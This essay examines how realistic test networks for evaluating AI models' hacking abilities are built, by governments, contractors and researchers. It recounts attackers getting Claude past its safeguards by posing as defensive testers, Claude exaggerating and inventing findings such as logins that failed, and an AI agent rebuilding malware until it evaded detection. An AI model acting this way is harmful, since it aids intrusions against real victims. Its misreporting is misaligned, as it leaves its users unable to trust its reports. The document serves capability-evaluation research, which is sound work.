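### Following a command to the pump

How much of this hardware does a test need? Suppose a model has reached a water utility's control network and orders a pump to run at full speed.

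First, the controller has to read the message. Industrial equipment uses standard message formats such as Modbus, and a virtual controller, which is a program on a server, can read and answer messages in these formats well enough.

Next, the controller runs its own program, which might block the order if the tank is already full. A virtual controller can do this too if the builder has the utility's program. Free tools imitate the controller roughly. Some manufacturers sell more accurate software versions of their controllers, which engineers use to test a change before loading it onto the real device.

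Many tests can stop there, once the virtual controller has obeyed the model's command.

The tester needs a physical controller of the right model and version if the attack uses a flaw in the controller's firmware, the built-in software underneath the utility's program. A virtual controller may run different code, so it may lack that flaw or have others that the real device doesn't. Controllers are sold commercially, though a version from 15 years ago may be hard to find.

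Timing is another reason, especially in electricity. A generator that has separated from the grid might run at 61 cycles a second while the grid runs at 60, so the two drift apart by a full cycle, or 360 degrees, every second. A protective relay, a device that stops dangerous connections, might block them from reconnecting once they are more than 20 degrees apart, which happens about 56 milliseconds after they are aligned. If a virtual relay on a busy server uses readings that are 50 milliseconds old, the actual gap will be 18 degrees larger than the one it measures. It could allow a connection at 35 degrees that a real relay would have blocked, and the testers would wrongly credit the model with destroying the generator.

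The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why leaving out safety equipment is a bad way to save money. Many plants have separate devices that shut down a process when a pressure or temperature goes too high, regardless of the main controller's commands. If the copy leaves them out, almost any attacker who reaches the controls can cause a disaster in the test. The copy also needs the devices' settings, which matter as much as the hardware.

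The last step is the physical effect, which testers can usually calculate even when the controllers are real. In a hardware-in-the-loop set-up, a computer works out the water level or voltage from moment to moment, sends it to the physical controller as if it came from a sensor, and feeds the controller's response back into the calculation. Idaho does this with a real-time grid simulator, and universities and companies can buy similar machines. Testers need sixteen miles of transmission line only when they don't trust the calculation or want to see whether something really breaks.

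Few builders publish prices, but an ordinary industrial controller costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, while Idaho's grid cost nearly $40 million. Skilled labour probably costs more than the controllers. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory estimates that rebuilding one sophisticated attack by hand costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### Copies outside government

Private firms sell copies of infrastructure that include real hardware. SimSpace's *The Air-Gap Dilemma* describes four levels of realism, from free emulators to equipment from the customer's own site. The company argues that virtual controllers can't reproduce how a particular controller or safety relay responds under attack. It has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the alternative, but its point about firmware and timing is sound.

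SimSpace claims in its marketing that its top level is an exact replica of the customer's equipment. The figures it offers in support, such as 48% faster detection of breaches, measure how well customers' defences performed, not how closely the copy matched the plant. CybExer's *Cyber Ranges for Utilities* advertises on-premises and subscription ranges and lists many customers, but gives almost no technical detail. A buyer could ask either firm to send the same commands to the copy and to a spare controller from the plant, and compare the responses.

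Even so, a copy on the operator's premises has a large advantage because the operator's diagrams never leave. SimSpace, for example, installs its range inside the customer's own secure network. The operator doesn't have to trust an outside evaluator with the diagrams, and no ministry has to compel their disclosure. However, the AI developer must either install its model on the operator's machines or agree to a tightly controlled connection, and many developers will dislike the first option.

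Equipment manufacturers test new firmware in their own laboratories before releasing it, and they know things about their controllers that operators and the government don't. Idaho's programme for testing OT components works with industry partners to decide which components matter most, so the government's knowledge in this area comes partly from companies.

Universities have built physical plants as well. iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, has a small working water treatment plant, a water distribution network and an electric power testbed. They are connected, so researchers can study a small version of the cross-operator problem, in which trouble in one system affects another. Singapore's defence ministry helped set up iTrust, so it isn't a purely private example, but university engineers run it, and researchers elsewhere have used its published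 data for years. The Cardiff factory network and the water tank with the Siemens controller are even smaller, and AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, is a state evaluator's simulation with no power grid.

Private builders can also make realistic replicas of infrastructure. A ministry has to ask the operator for drawings just as they do, and the government models open to public view are copies of typical plants. A utility that hires a competent range builder could therefore get a replica closer to its own system than anything in the federal collection.

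The claim that only governments can build realistic target networks is stronger for large-scale ones. Hardly anyone but a government will spend ten years building a power grid for destructive testing, and no private firm can easily collect data from competing operators across a country. But governments have let outsiders use their equipment, and their own data has been patchy.

Governments may also have secret copies of particular sites that are far better than the ones they discuss publicly, and outsiders can't rule this out. But a buyer can't commission a test on a replica whose existence is secret, and if an evaluator claimed to have used one, others would have to take the claim on trust.

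## Testing against classified systems and with classified benchmarks

The case that only governments can build realistic target networks is strongest when the network is classified. A water company can show its drawings to a range builder it trusts, but sharing the plans of a secret military network without permission is a crime.

Most tests don't need such plans, and even an attack on the military may not start on a secret network. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien quote their colleague Jam Kraprayoon, who says small contractors make up roughly 80% of the US defence industrial base. These firms hold sensitive military data but often can't afford to defend it against foreign governments, and Chinese groups have used them as a way in. A private builder can copy a small contractor's office network. The classified plans are needed only if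 the test also covers the ministry's secret machines, and few besides governments and their cleared suppliers would commission such a test.

### What a state can keep secret

A "classified test" can mean that the target network, the tasks, or the results are secret. A government can keep any one of these secret without the others.

A secret target network gives testers features they can't get elsewhere, such as the gateways that let approved files pass between a secret network and an ordinary one. But every builder and tester needs a security clearance, which must worsen the shortage of skilled range builders that Ghanem described. The developer also has to install the model on site or agree to a controlled connection, as with a copy on an operator's premises.

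Secret tasks can run on a network of products that anyone can buy. Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training their models for the test and attackers from learning from it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* argues that detailed offensive benchmarks could show malicious users how to improve their own systems. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, mostly criticizes the American government's secrecy but accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

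Published answers can also spoil a test, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found when a model looked up solutions online. If those solutions had been in its training data, the model might have recalled the planted route without searching, and the testers might never have noticed.

However, an evaluator can get most of this protection by not publishing the tasks, which any company can do without giving its staff clearances. Classification adds criminal penalties for leaks and lets testers use material that is already secret, such as an agency's unpublished exploits. It adds very little to a test whose planted route is made of reused passwords.

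Keeping results secret helps stop adversaries from learning which models can break into which systems, but it also withholds that information from people who could use it to protect themselves, such as a hospital deciding how urgently to replace old servers. Secret results can still get out, sometimes in a worse form than if the government had published them.

### Mythos and the classified systems

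One example of testing against classified systems, from June 2026, involved Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying and codebreaking agency.

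An unnamed official then gave the Associated Press a much milder account, published in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in joint tests by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but that this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), another official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was part of a red-teaming effort, in which authorised testers attack internal networks to find their weaknesses.

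These accounts describe very different abilities. A model that finds a flaw in a server doesn't yet have a foothold in the network, and it may be far from taking it over. The officials didn't say how many systems they tested, what access Mythos started with, whether anyone was defending the systems, or how much the human testers did. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these accounts whether Mythos could break into a classified network unaided.

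The episode does show that the agencies could test a model on the real systems, which a private evaluator can't do without permission. Unlike a replica, the real systems have no missing features. The agencies seem to have continued this kind of testing. In August, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks. The agency was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

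But a live secret network makes a poor benchmark. Testers can't wipe it after every run, let the model break things, or keep it unchanged for a year so that the next model faces the same problem. They need a copy, or a set of separate tasks, to get repeatable scores.

The agencies also needed a private company's model. Some NSA analysts lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, when another part of the government restricted its export in June.

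### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The American government's main attempt at a repeatable secret test comes from President Trump's order of 2 June 2026. In section 3, the White House gave the job to the Treasury, to the Department of War (the order's name for the Defense Department) through the NSA, and to Homeland Security through its cyber defence agency, CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. NIST houses CAISI, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

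The departments had to develop the "classified benchmarking process" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The public text gives no number or example. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see its own model's result.

The NSA's director then makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and others. The phrase is ambiguous because the sentence before it in the original text covers both setting the threshold and applying it to a model. Most commentators think it means the director decides which models are covered. Under either reading, the NSA helps write the test and its director makes the final decision on an important part of it.

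A separate voluntary framework covers the access. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Nothing in the section may be read as creating mandatory licensing or approval for new models.

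Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as saying that a developer can decline the programme but not the label. He reads the order correctly, but the NSA can't easily run an unreleased model that its developer won't hand over, so an uncooperative developer would probably get the label only after release.

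An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Theo Bearman, whom Rosen and O'Brien also quote, warned that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time that companies gave them. Thirty days is enough for many runs on a target network, since even the long takeover of an undefended network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues described took about 48 hours. But it is too short to build a serious replica from scratch, so the network has to be ready before the model arrives.

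No public source shows whether the benchmark uses full target networks. "Benchmarking process" could mean a faithful copy of a ministry's network with a team defending it, or 200 capture-the-flag challenges run in a secure room. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order also leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work of developing the benchmark, and with what resources. People who cite the benchmark as evidence that states build more realistic networks are guessing about its contents.

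### What has happened since August

The administration announced in early August that it had met its deadline. It didn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Fortune (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July.

The White House told developers that the programme wouldn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. That is a large gap for a test of hacking ability, because a developer can't withdraw a downloaded model if it turns out to be dangerous.

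Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a panel on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He didn't name any participating companies, and Defense One noted that the remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully running. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

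Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act and described the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

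The strongest sign that the government is using its tests is a 6 December article, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article doesn't identify the models, the tests or the sources for these claims. If the article is accurate, the reviews have more force than the word "voluntary" suggests, but it doesn't show that the classified benchmark led to the decisions or that a target network was involved.

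### Checking a test that nobody can see

Outsiders can't judge how realistic a target network is if they don't know whether it exists. They also can't check that the agencies treat every developer alike, and even honest testers could fail to do so if they did too few runs.

The real threshold for the label is secret, but suppose a model gets the label if it succeeds in at least half of ten runs on some network. A model with a true success rate of 40% would get the label by luck about 37% of the time. Two companies that submitted models of exactly this ability would get different results in about 46% of cases. With 50 runs per model, that falls to about 18%. A company that got the label when its rival didn't would want to know how many runs there were, but under the current arrangement it may never find out.

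Secret findings had already disrupted access to AI models before the benchmark was due. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. The concern turned out to involve a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) from Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators.

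In their letter of 3 August, the five senators called for a public framework and asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked how a company could submit its own technical evidence and appeal against a decision. A month later, 28 organisations ranging from Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) helped to lead that letter.

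The senators invited officials to put sensitive material in a classified annex, and the organisations accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. These exceptions largely address the worry that publication would help attackers. An attacker gains nothing useful from knowing that a network has 60 machines and working detection tools, or that each model gets 50 runs and a certain token budget. The published account of The Last Ones includes the number of steps and milestones, from which readers can learn a lot about the test without getting a usable attack.

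The government has good reasons for keeping exploits that work against real systems secret, along with lists of the attacks an agency can detect, but it hasn't given a public reason for withholding the number of test runs.

### CAISI's way into classified settings

CAISI had arranged its own access to classified systems a month before the order. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI's agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI on 5 May. The agreements "support testing in classified environments" and build on renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't keep evaluators from seeing what a model can do. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

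Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. This is a sensible split, since a civilian office keeps the relationship with the companies while people from agencies with classified knowledge help with the parts that need it. The notice doesn't describe what the classified environments contain, so they could be copies of classified networks or just secure rooms for running the model.

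Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had CAISI delete the announcement within days because it would conflict with the coming order. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. This must have made it difficult for CAISI to run an interagency taskforce.

CAISI's evaluation reports stopped as well. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause them while the government carried out the order. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican U.S. senator, responded on 26 June with a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise but argued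 that open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers.

By November the Associated Press was stating as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research, in a story carried by ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The halt is therefore well established, though accounts of who ordered it still depend on anonymous officials. CAISI is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

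People in Washington disagree about which agency can do this work. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models. Some of Gold's sources say the same of CAISI and think the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the testing. CAISI has about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, while Britain's AISI has three times as many staff.

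Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave CNN the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. This test does need a government, because only someone who already has the secret can recognise it in the model's answer, but it doesn't need a target network.

### Who builds classified ranges

Governments often hire contractors to build their secret ranges. One example is the National Cyber Range, which the US military uses to test its systems against attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started it in the late 2000s and had several contractors compete to design it. Lockheed Martin, a private defence company, built the range in Orlando, Florida, and DARPA handed it over to the Pentagon's testing office in 2012. It can host separate tests at different levels of secrecy at the same time. The Pentagon decided who could use the range and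 what they could see, but it didn't need government employees to build it.

That was long before today's AI models, which defence contractors have since started testing too. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model independently carried out a full intrusion "against a real network", from reconnaissance to control of the central directory. The firm sells cyber services to the government and has an interest in alarming results. It also cleared the report for public release, so the report is weak evidence about classified ranges, but it suggests that at least one company used to secret work also knows how to test AI attackers.

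In October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu recommended in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that the assessments be given to federally funded research and development centres. This would bring outside builders and testers closer to the NSA's benchmark. Universities or nonprofits usually run these centres, which do research for the government under long-term agreements. Liu names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience of classified cyber work.

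Under the plan, the agencies named in the order would still write the benchmark. A developer would give its model directly to one of the centres, which would run the tests in an isolated environment and keep full logs. For each standard, the centre would report whether the model exceeds the threshold or that the result is undetermined, and would describe its methods and their limits. The NSA's director would still make the decision. Liu borrows this arrangement from the government's process for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

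The Federation of American Scientists proposal puts the cost at roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Even the low estimate for the first year is twice CAISI's annual budget. The proposal also acknowledges that adding another organisation to the chain would slow things down.

Liu argues that the centres would be independent because AI companies don't fund them. That is an advantage over an evaluator that depends on the companies' fees. But the money would come from agencies that the order put in charge of the benchmark, so a centre might hesitate to call its sponsor's target network unrealistic. Any such criticism would go into a classified report, so the plan would add expert checking inside the government but nobody outside could judge the result.

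The government hasn't adopted the proposal. Still, the proposal and the National Cyber Range show that only a government can clear the staff, approve the building and release the plans, but that a company or a university laboratory can then build the network.

A defence supplier that wants to know whether a model could break into its classified network should find an agency willing to sponsor the test, and settle in writing who may see the logs and the result, before hiring anyone to build a copy of the network. The agency may refuse, and without its sponsorship even a highly skilled builder can't lawfully make the copy.

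## Reproducing the methods of real attackers

Finally, only states supposedly know how hostile intelligence services work. It isn't obvious what a test would use this knowledge for, because the model is the attacker and chooses its own methods.

### Where tradecraft enters a test

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their attacking model an entry point, some objectives and the general stages of an intrusion, but no script. Testers can't give a model much more than that if they want to measure whether it can carry out an intrusion unaided.

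Knowledge of real attackers matters more for the rest of the test. AISI has experts arrange the weaknesses in its ranges into chains, and these make a better test when they consist of mistakes that intruders really exploit rather than clever puzzles. The defences also have to resemble the ones intruders meet. The objective should match the attacker too, since a spy may want to read a ministry's email for a year, while a ransomware gang wants to lock the ministry's servers within days.

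Testers also need a standard of comparison. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and only people who know how experts work can make that estimate. Most AI developers don't compare their models with the best state hackers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists the thresholds at which the Forum's members consider a model's hacking ability dangerous. Most concern models that help people with little expertise or carry out whole attacks alone. Microsoft's highest threshold is an exception because it includes helping a well-resourced expert against hardened targets. Developers don't need secret intelligence to decide what counts as reaching most of the other thresholds.

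### Who knows what about attackers

An intelligence agency can intercept a hostile intelligence service's messages or get into its computers. The agency may learn about tools before anyone uses them, and about break-ins that the victims never noticed. No company can lawfully collect intelligence this way. Outsiders don't know how much of this intelligence agencies have, or how often it would change the design of a test. Agencies probably pay less attention to ordinary criminals than to foreign governments.

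Some agencies also keep unpublished exploits. A builder could plant one of the underlying flaws in a target network to see whether the model finds something that isn't in its training data. But the test only needs a flaw the model hasn't seen before, and a programmer can write one into custom software. Using a secret flaw is also risky, because if the model runs in its developer's data centre, the exploit may end up in the developer's logs.

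Private firms that investigate break-ins for victims can read the victims' logs and examine the tools that intruders leave behind. The Frontier Model Forum recommends M-Trends, a report that the security firm Mandiant bases on such investigations, as a source for deciding which attacks to worry about. Investigators don't learn about intrusions that nobody detected, or about victims who never called them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group at MITRE, warned that its data on attacks was limited to what security vendors had provided, and that this introduced biases. Firms that break into clients' networks for a fee, such as SpecterOps, know which routes work, but they imitate attackers under rules that the client has agreed to.

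Anyone can use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques published by MITRE, an American nonprofit. MITRE draws mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports, and updates the catalogue twice a year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A builder can use the catalogue to check whether a network leaves out a common kind of attack. But it omits techniques that nobody has reported publicly, and a builder would still have to turn the listed techniques into a working intrusion.

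Turning a list of attackers' methods into an executable scenario takes a lot of labour. MITRE's own evaluation programme published only 14 such scenarios from 2019 to 2025, according to *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), which proposes using language models to do the work. *ScenarioForge* (2026) points out that a model can write a convincing account of an attack that the range lacks the software to run. The project therefore ties each scenario to resources that exist, mostly from a public collection of vulnerable software, and has released 226 fixed scenarios. If such tools work well, builders will rely less on secret information for variety, though they will still have to judge which scenarios resemble real attacks.

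### The espionage campaign that used Claude

AI developers have a newer source, the records of attackers who use their models. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

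The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and using an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The group relied mostly on open-source tools, so testers can give a model much the same tools. People chose the targets and approved each major escalation, so a model that breaks in without human help has done something harder than Claude did in this campaign. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting logins that didn't work. Testers should therefore check what a model has obtained rather than rely on its account.

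If Anthropic is right about who was behind the campaign, a private company learned in detail how a state-backed group operates, which supposedly only states can know. But Anthropic's report gives no technical evidence for the attribution. The company could also see only the part of the operation that went through Claude, and it would have missed the group completely if the attackers had run a model on their own computers.

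A larger set of Anthropic's records has the same gap. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK. Of these accounts, 69% had used AI to develop tools such as malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement. Attacks on the central directory were also less common than in ordinary intrusions. A builder who assumed these figures described real attacks in full would leave out much of what happens inside a network. The attackers may have done that part by hand or with other software, which Anthropic couldn't observe. The sample also isn't random, because the researchers picked accounts with enough detail to analyse.

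The same analysis exposed a gap in ATT&CK. The espionage group used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude link the techniques and decide what to do next. ATT&CK had no entry for that, and Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

Knowledge of attackers also goes out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the espionage group's way of working. One group, which the company links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. A defended range that only looks for last year's malware would poorly reproduce the contest between that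 group and its victims. The group also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used them to reach travellers' devices, but test networks don't usually include hotels.

Even these records may understate what current models can do. Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic described in September involved its strongest models, and that case was the illicit copying of a model's abilities.

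### Rebuilding Equifax from public records

Private builders can use public information to model test networks on real attacks. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, describes ten hand-built networks of 25 to 50 machines. One copies the network in the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Another is inspired by the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US east coast. Two have common office layouts, and the other six have simple shapes, such as a chain in which each machine holds the login for another.

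The researchers took the details of the Equifax breach from a congressional report. The attackers got into two web servers through a known flaw, found a file of unencrypted logins on one of them, and used the logins to steal data from 48 databases. The researchers set up two web servers with the same flaw, put a login file on one, and filled 48 databases with fake personal data.

The copy has only those 50 machines and, apart from one dead-end web server, contains almost nothing outside the attackers' route. It therefore reproduces the breach far better than it reproduces the company's network. It is unclear from the public record whether the real file contained other logins, and the researchers assumed that it didn't, so a model attacking the copy never has to work out which logins are worth trying.

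The copy has no defenders either. Singer and colleagues note that Equifax wasn't actively monitoring its rules for spotting data theft, so the lack of defenders distorts this case less than most.

The Colonial Pipeline network is a looser imitation. It has 45 machines, and the model has to reach 15 critical actuators, the devices that move equipment such as valves. People feared at the time that the real attackers would get that far, but they aren't known to have done so. The attackers hit the company's office systems with ransomware, and Colonial shut the pipeline down itself as a precaution.

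The researchers first let six models attack the ten networks with ordinary tools. The models failed almost completely, according to Anthropic's summary, and the best result was a single file that Claude Sonnet 3.5 took from one of the chain networks. The researchers then added a software layer called Incalmo. The model chose general steps, such as looking for machines or moving to a database, and Incalmo worked out the commands and ran them. With Incalmo, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. All six models had at least partial success on the Equifax copy, and five did on the Colonial Pipeline network.

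By November 2025 the researchers had generated 30 more networks automatically. With the layer, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained at least one critical item in 37 of the 40 networks, while the best earlier system using the same model did so in three. This was a generous definition of success, since one item in one of five attempts was enough. The model obtained every critical item in only nine networks. On the Equifax copy, it took the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes. None of the experiments cost more than about $15 in model fees.

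The model and the layer produced these results together. The layer's designers wrote professional hackers' methods into it, and Anthropic acknowledged that the designers had built some of its tools with these networks in mind. When the researchers removed the general steps and left the models with a fixed set of smaller ones, none of ten models succeeded on any of the ten original networks. Much of the expertise therefore came from the layer, so the study is weak evidence about what those models could do unaided.

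Newer models depend less on such help. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the Equifax simulation with standard open-source tools in two of five attempts, though it still couldn't make meaningful progress on five of nine ranges without the layer. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, took this as a sign that automatic exploitation would be a major change in cybersecurity.

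A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It worked without a special layer of this kind, but it also faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

Singer and colleagues name realism as a limitation of their study, because companies treat the details of their networks as sensitive and publish little about them. This lack of public information is an obstacle for private builders, and often for governments too.

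### Routes that no attacker has used

In its successful attack on the Equifax copy, Sonnet 4.5 immediately recognised the web server's software and remembered the flaw, which had been famous since 2017. Remembering published flaws is a useful skill for an attacker, and it was enough to breach Equifax. But a test based on a famous breach reveals less about how the model would do against a firm whose weaknesses nobody has written about, and it can make the model look stronger than it is.

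Copying a past intrusion can also make a model look weaker, because the builder reproduces the route the attackers took and may leave out others they could have taken. Most of Singer and colleagues' hand-built networks have only one successful path. To measure partial progress, the researchers searched each model's results for keywords from a solution they had written. They acknowledged that this could miss other ways of reaching the same point, and they checked the logs by hand to reduce the problem.

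Suppose a model finds the planted route in 30% of runs. The real network has the same route plus five others that no attacker has used, and the model has a 10% chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, it gets in about 59% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The copy would reproduce the known attack perfectly and still leave out almost half of the risk. These numbers are invented, and on a real network the extra routes could also waste the model's time.

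This problem could get worse as models improve, because human attackers' habits reflect what is hard for humans. Someone who already has a working password has little reason to read 4,000 old maintenance notes, so investigators seldom report it. A model can read them quickly. In the espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests at peak, often several a second. Agencies' secret knowledge of foreign spies' past operations wouldn't fix this, since most of it is also about people.

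Builders can reduce the problem while still using real cases. They can keep the layout of a past breach but replace the famous flaw with an obscure one, and add weaknesses that the original attackers never used. They can also score only the outcome, such as whether the data left the network, regardless of how the model achieved it. Some testers have gone further and used networks with no planted route.

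### What an agency can still add

Supporters of the argument for states can reasonably reply that, even if the model needs no training in hacking, government agencies may know better than anyone which targets hostile services want and which defences give them trouble. Anthropic credited Pacific Northwest National Laboratory with expertise as well as equipment. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* says that a centre run by the National Cyber Security Centre and a ministry is exploring how to use frontier models in the government's cyber defence. That work should teach officials things about government networks that an outside builder would struggle to learn.

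Private companies also know about some targets. Anthropic's September report describes the Russian-linked group stealing the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, along with a development kit for a drone's vision system. A builder could infer that a small drone supplier's network is a sensible one to copy, with the design files as the objective. But Anthropic knew about the thefts only because the group used Claude, and an agency may know about similar groups that don't.

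An agency can often share what it knows about attackers' methods without revealing how it found out. For example, it can advise the builder of a test network to include a supplier's remote-access account without disclosing whose messages it intercepted. New Zealand's centre did something similar when it published its finding about administrators' stolen logins. But the builder can't check advice whose basis is secret, and won't know when it has gone out of date.

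Advice isn't enough if the buyer wants to know whether a model is as capable as a particular hostile service, because only someone who knows that service's unpublished methods can make the comparison. An agency could still use a network built by a private firm. Its staff would attack the network as they believe the hostile service would, then compare their results with the model's.

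## Commissioning a private evaluator or range builder

A buyer whose test needs no state secrets can hire a private firm to run it, rent a range, or download one for free. Some of these tests use targets with weaknesses the builder planted, while others use ordinary products whose weaknesses may still be undiscovered.

### Real products with no planted route

FrontierCyber is the most developed test using ordinary products. It came out in late June 2026 after about six months of work, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Its targets include phones, routers, databases and image-processing software that people use. Irregular doesn't plant weaknesses in them or tell the model how to attack.

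Irregular fixes the target, the objective and the starting position, which includes the model's initial access, tools, information and token budget. In one phone challenge, the model starts with an app that has no special permissions and must copy a file from the Downloads folder. In a much harder one, the model can only send the phone a text message and must gain access that survives a restart. One software challenge is to write a spreadsheet file that makes the program opening it read memory it shouldn't.

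To verify success, Irregular hides a string that the model can obtain only by achieving the objective. It also leaves markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so the testers install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never finishes the challenge.

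A phone bought in a shop is as realistic as any a government could supply. But a phone isn't a network, so this is only indirect evidence against the claim that only governments can build realistic target networks. Buyers also need to check the settings, even when a test uses real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes that OpenAI model running its own code inside a common browser. The testers had turned off the browser's content sandbox, which normally confines such code, so the model would have needed another flaw to take over an ordinary user's browser.

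### Guessing how hard a test is

Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is before any model tries it, whereas a builder who plants a route knows roughly how hard it is to follow. The prediction depends on factors such as the programming language, how closely people have examined the code, how often they have found flaws in it, and how many steps an attack is likely to take. For a phone, the company scores the nearest software equivalent and multiplies the result to allow for the entry point, the objective and the device's settings. It then puts each challenge in one of four bands, from Easy to Elite. After the runs, it compares its predictions with what the models did, and experts review the attacks that need interpretation.

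The published results suggest the predictions are rough. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the same set.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

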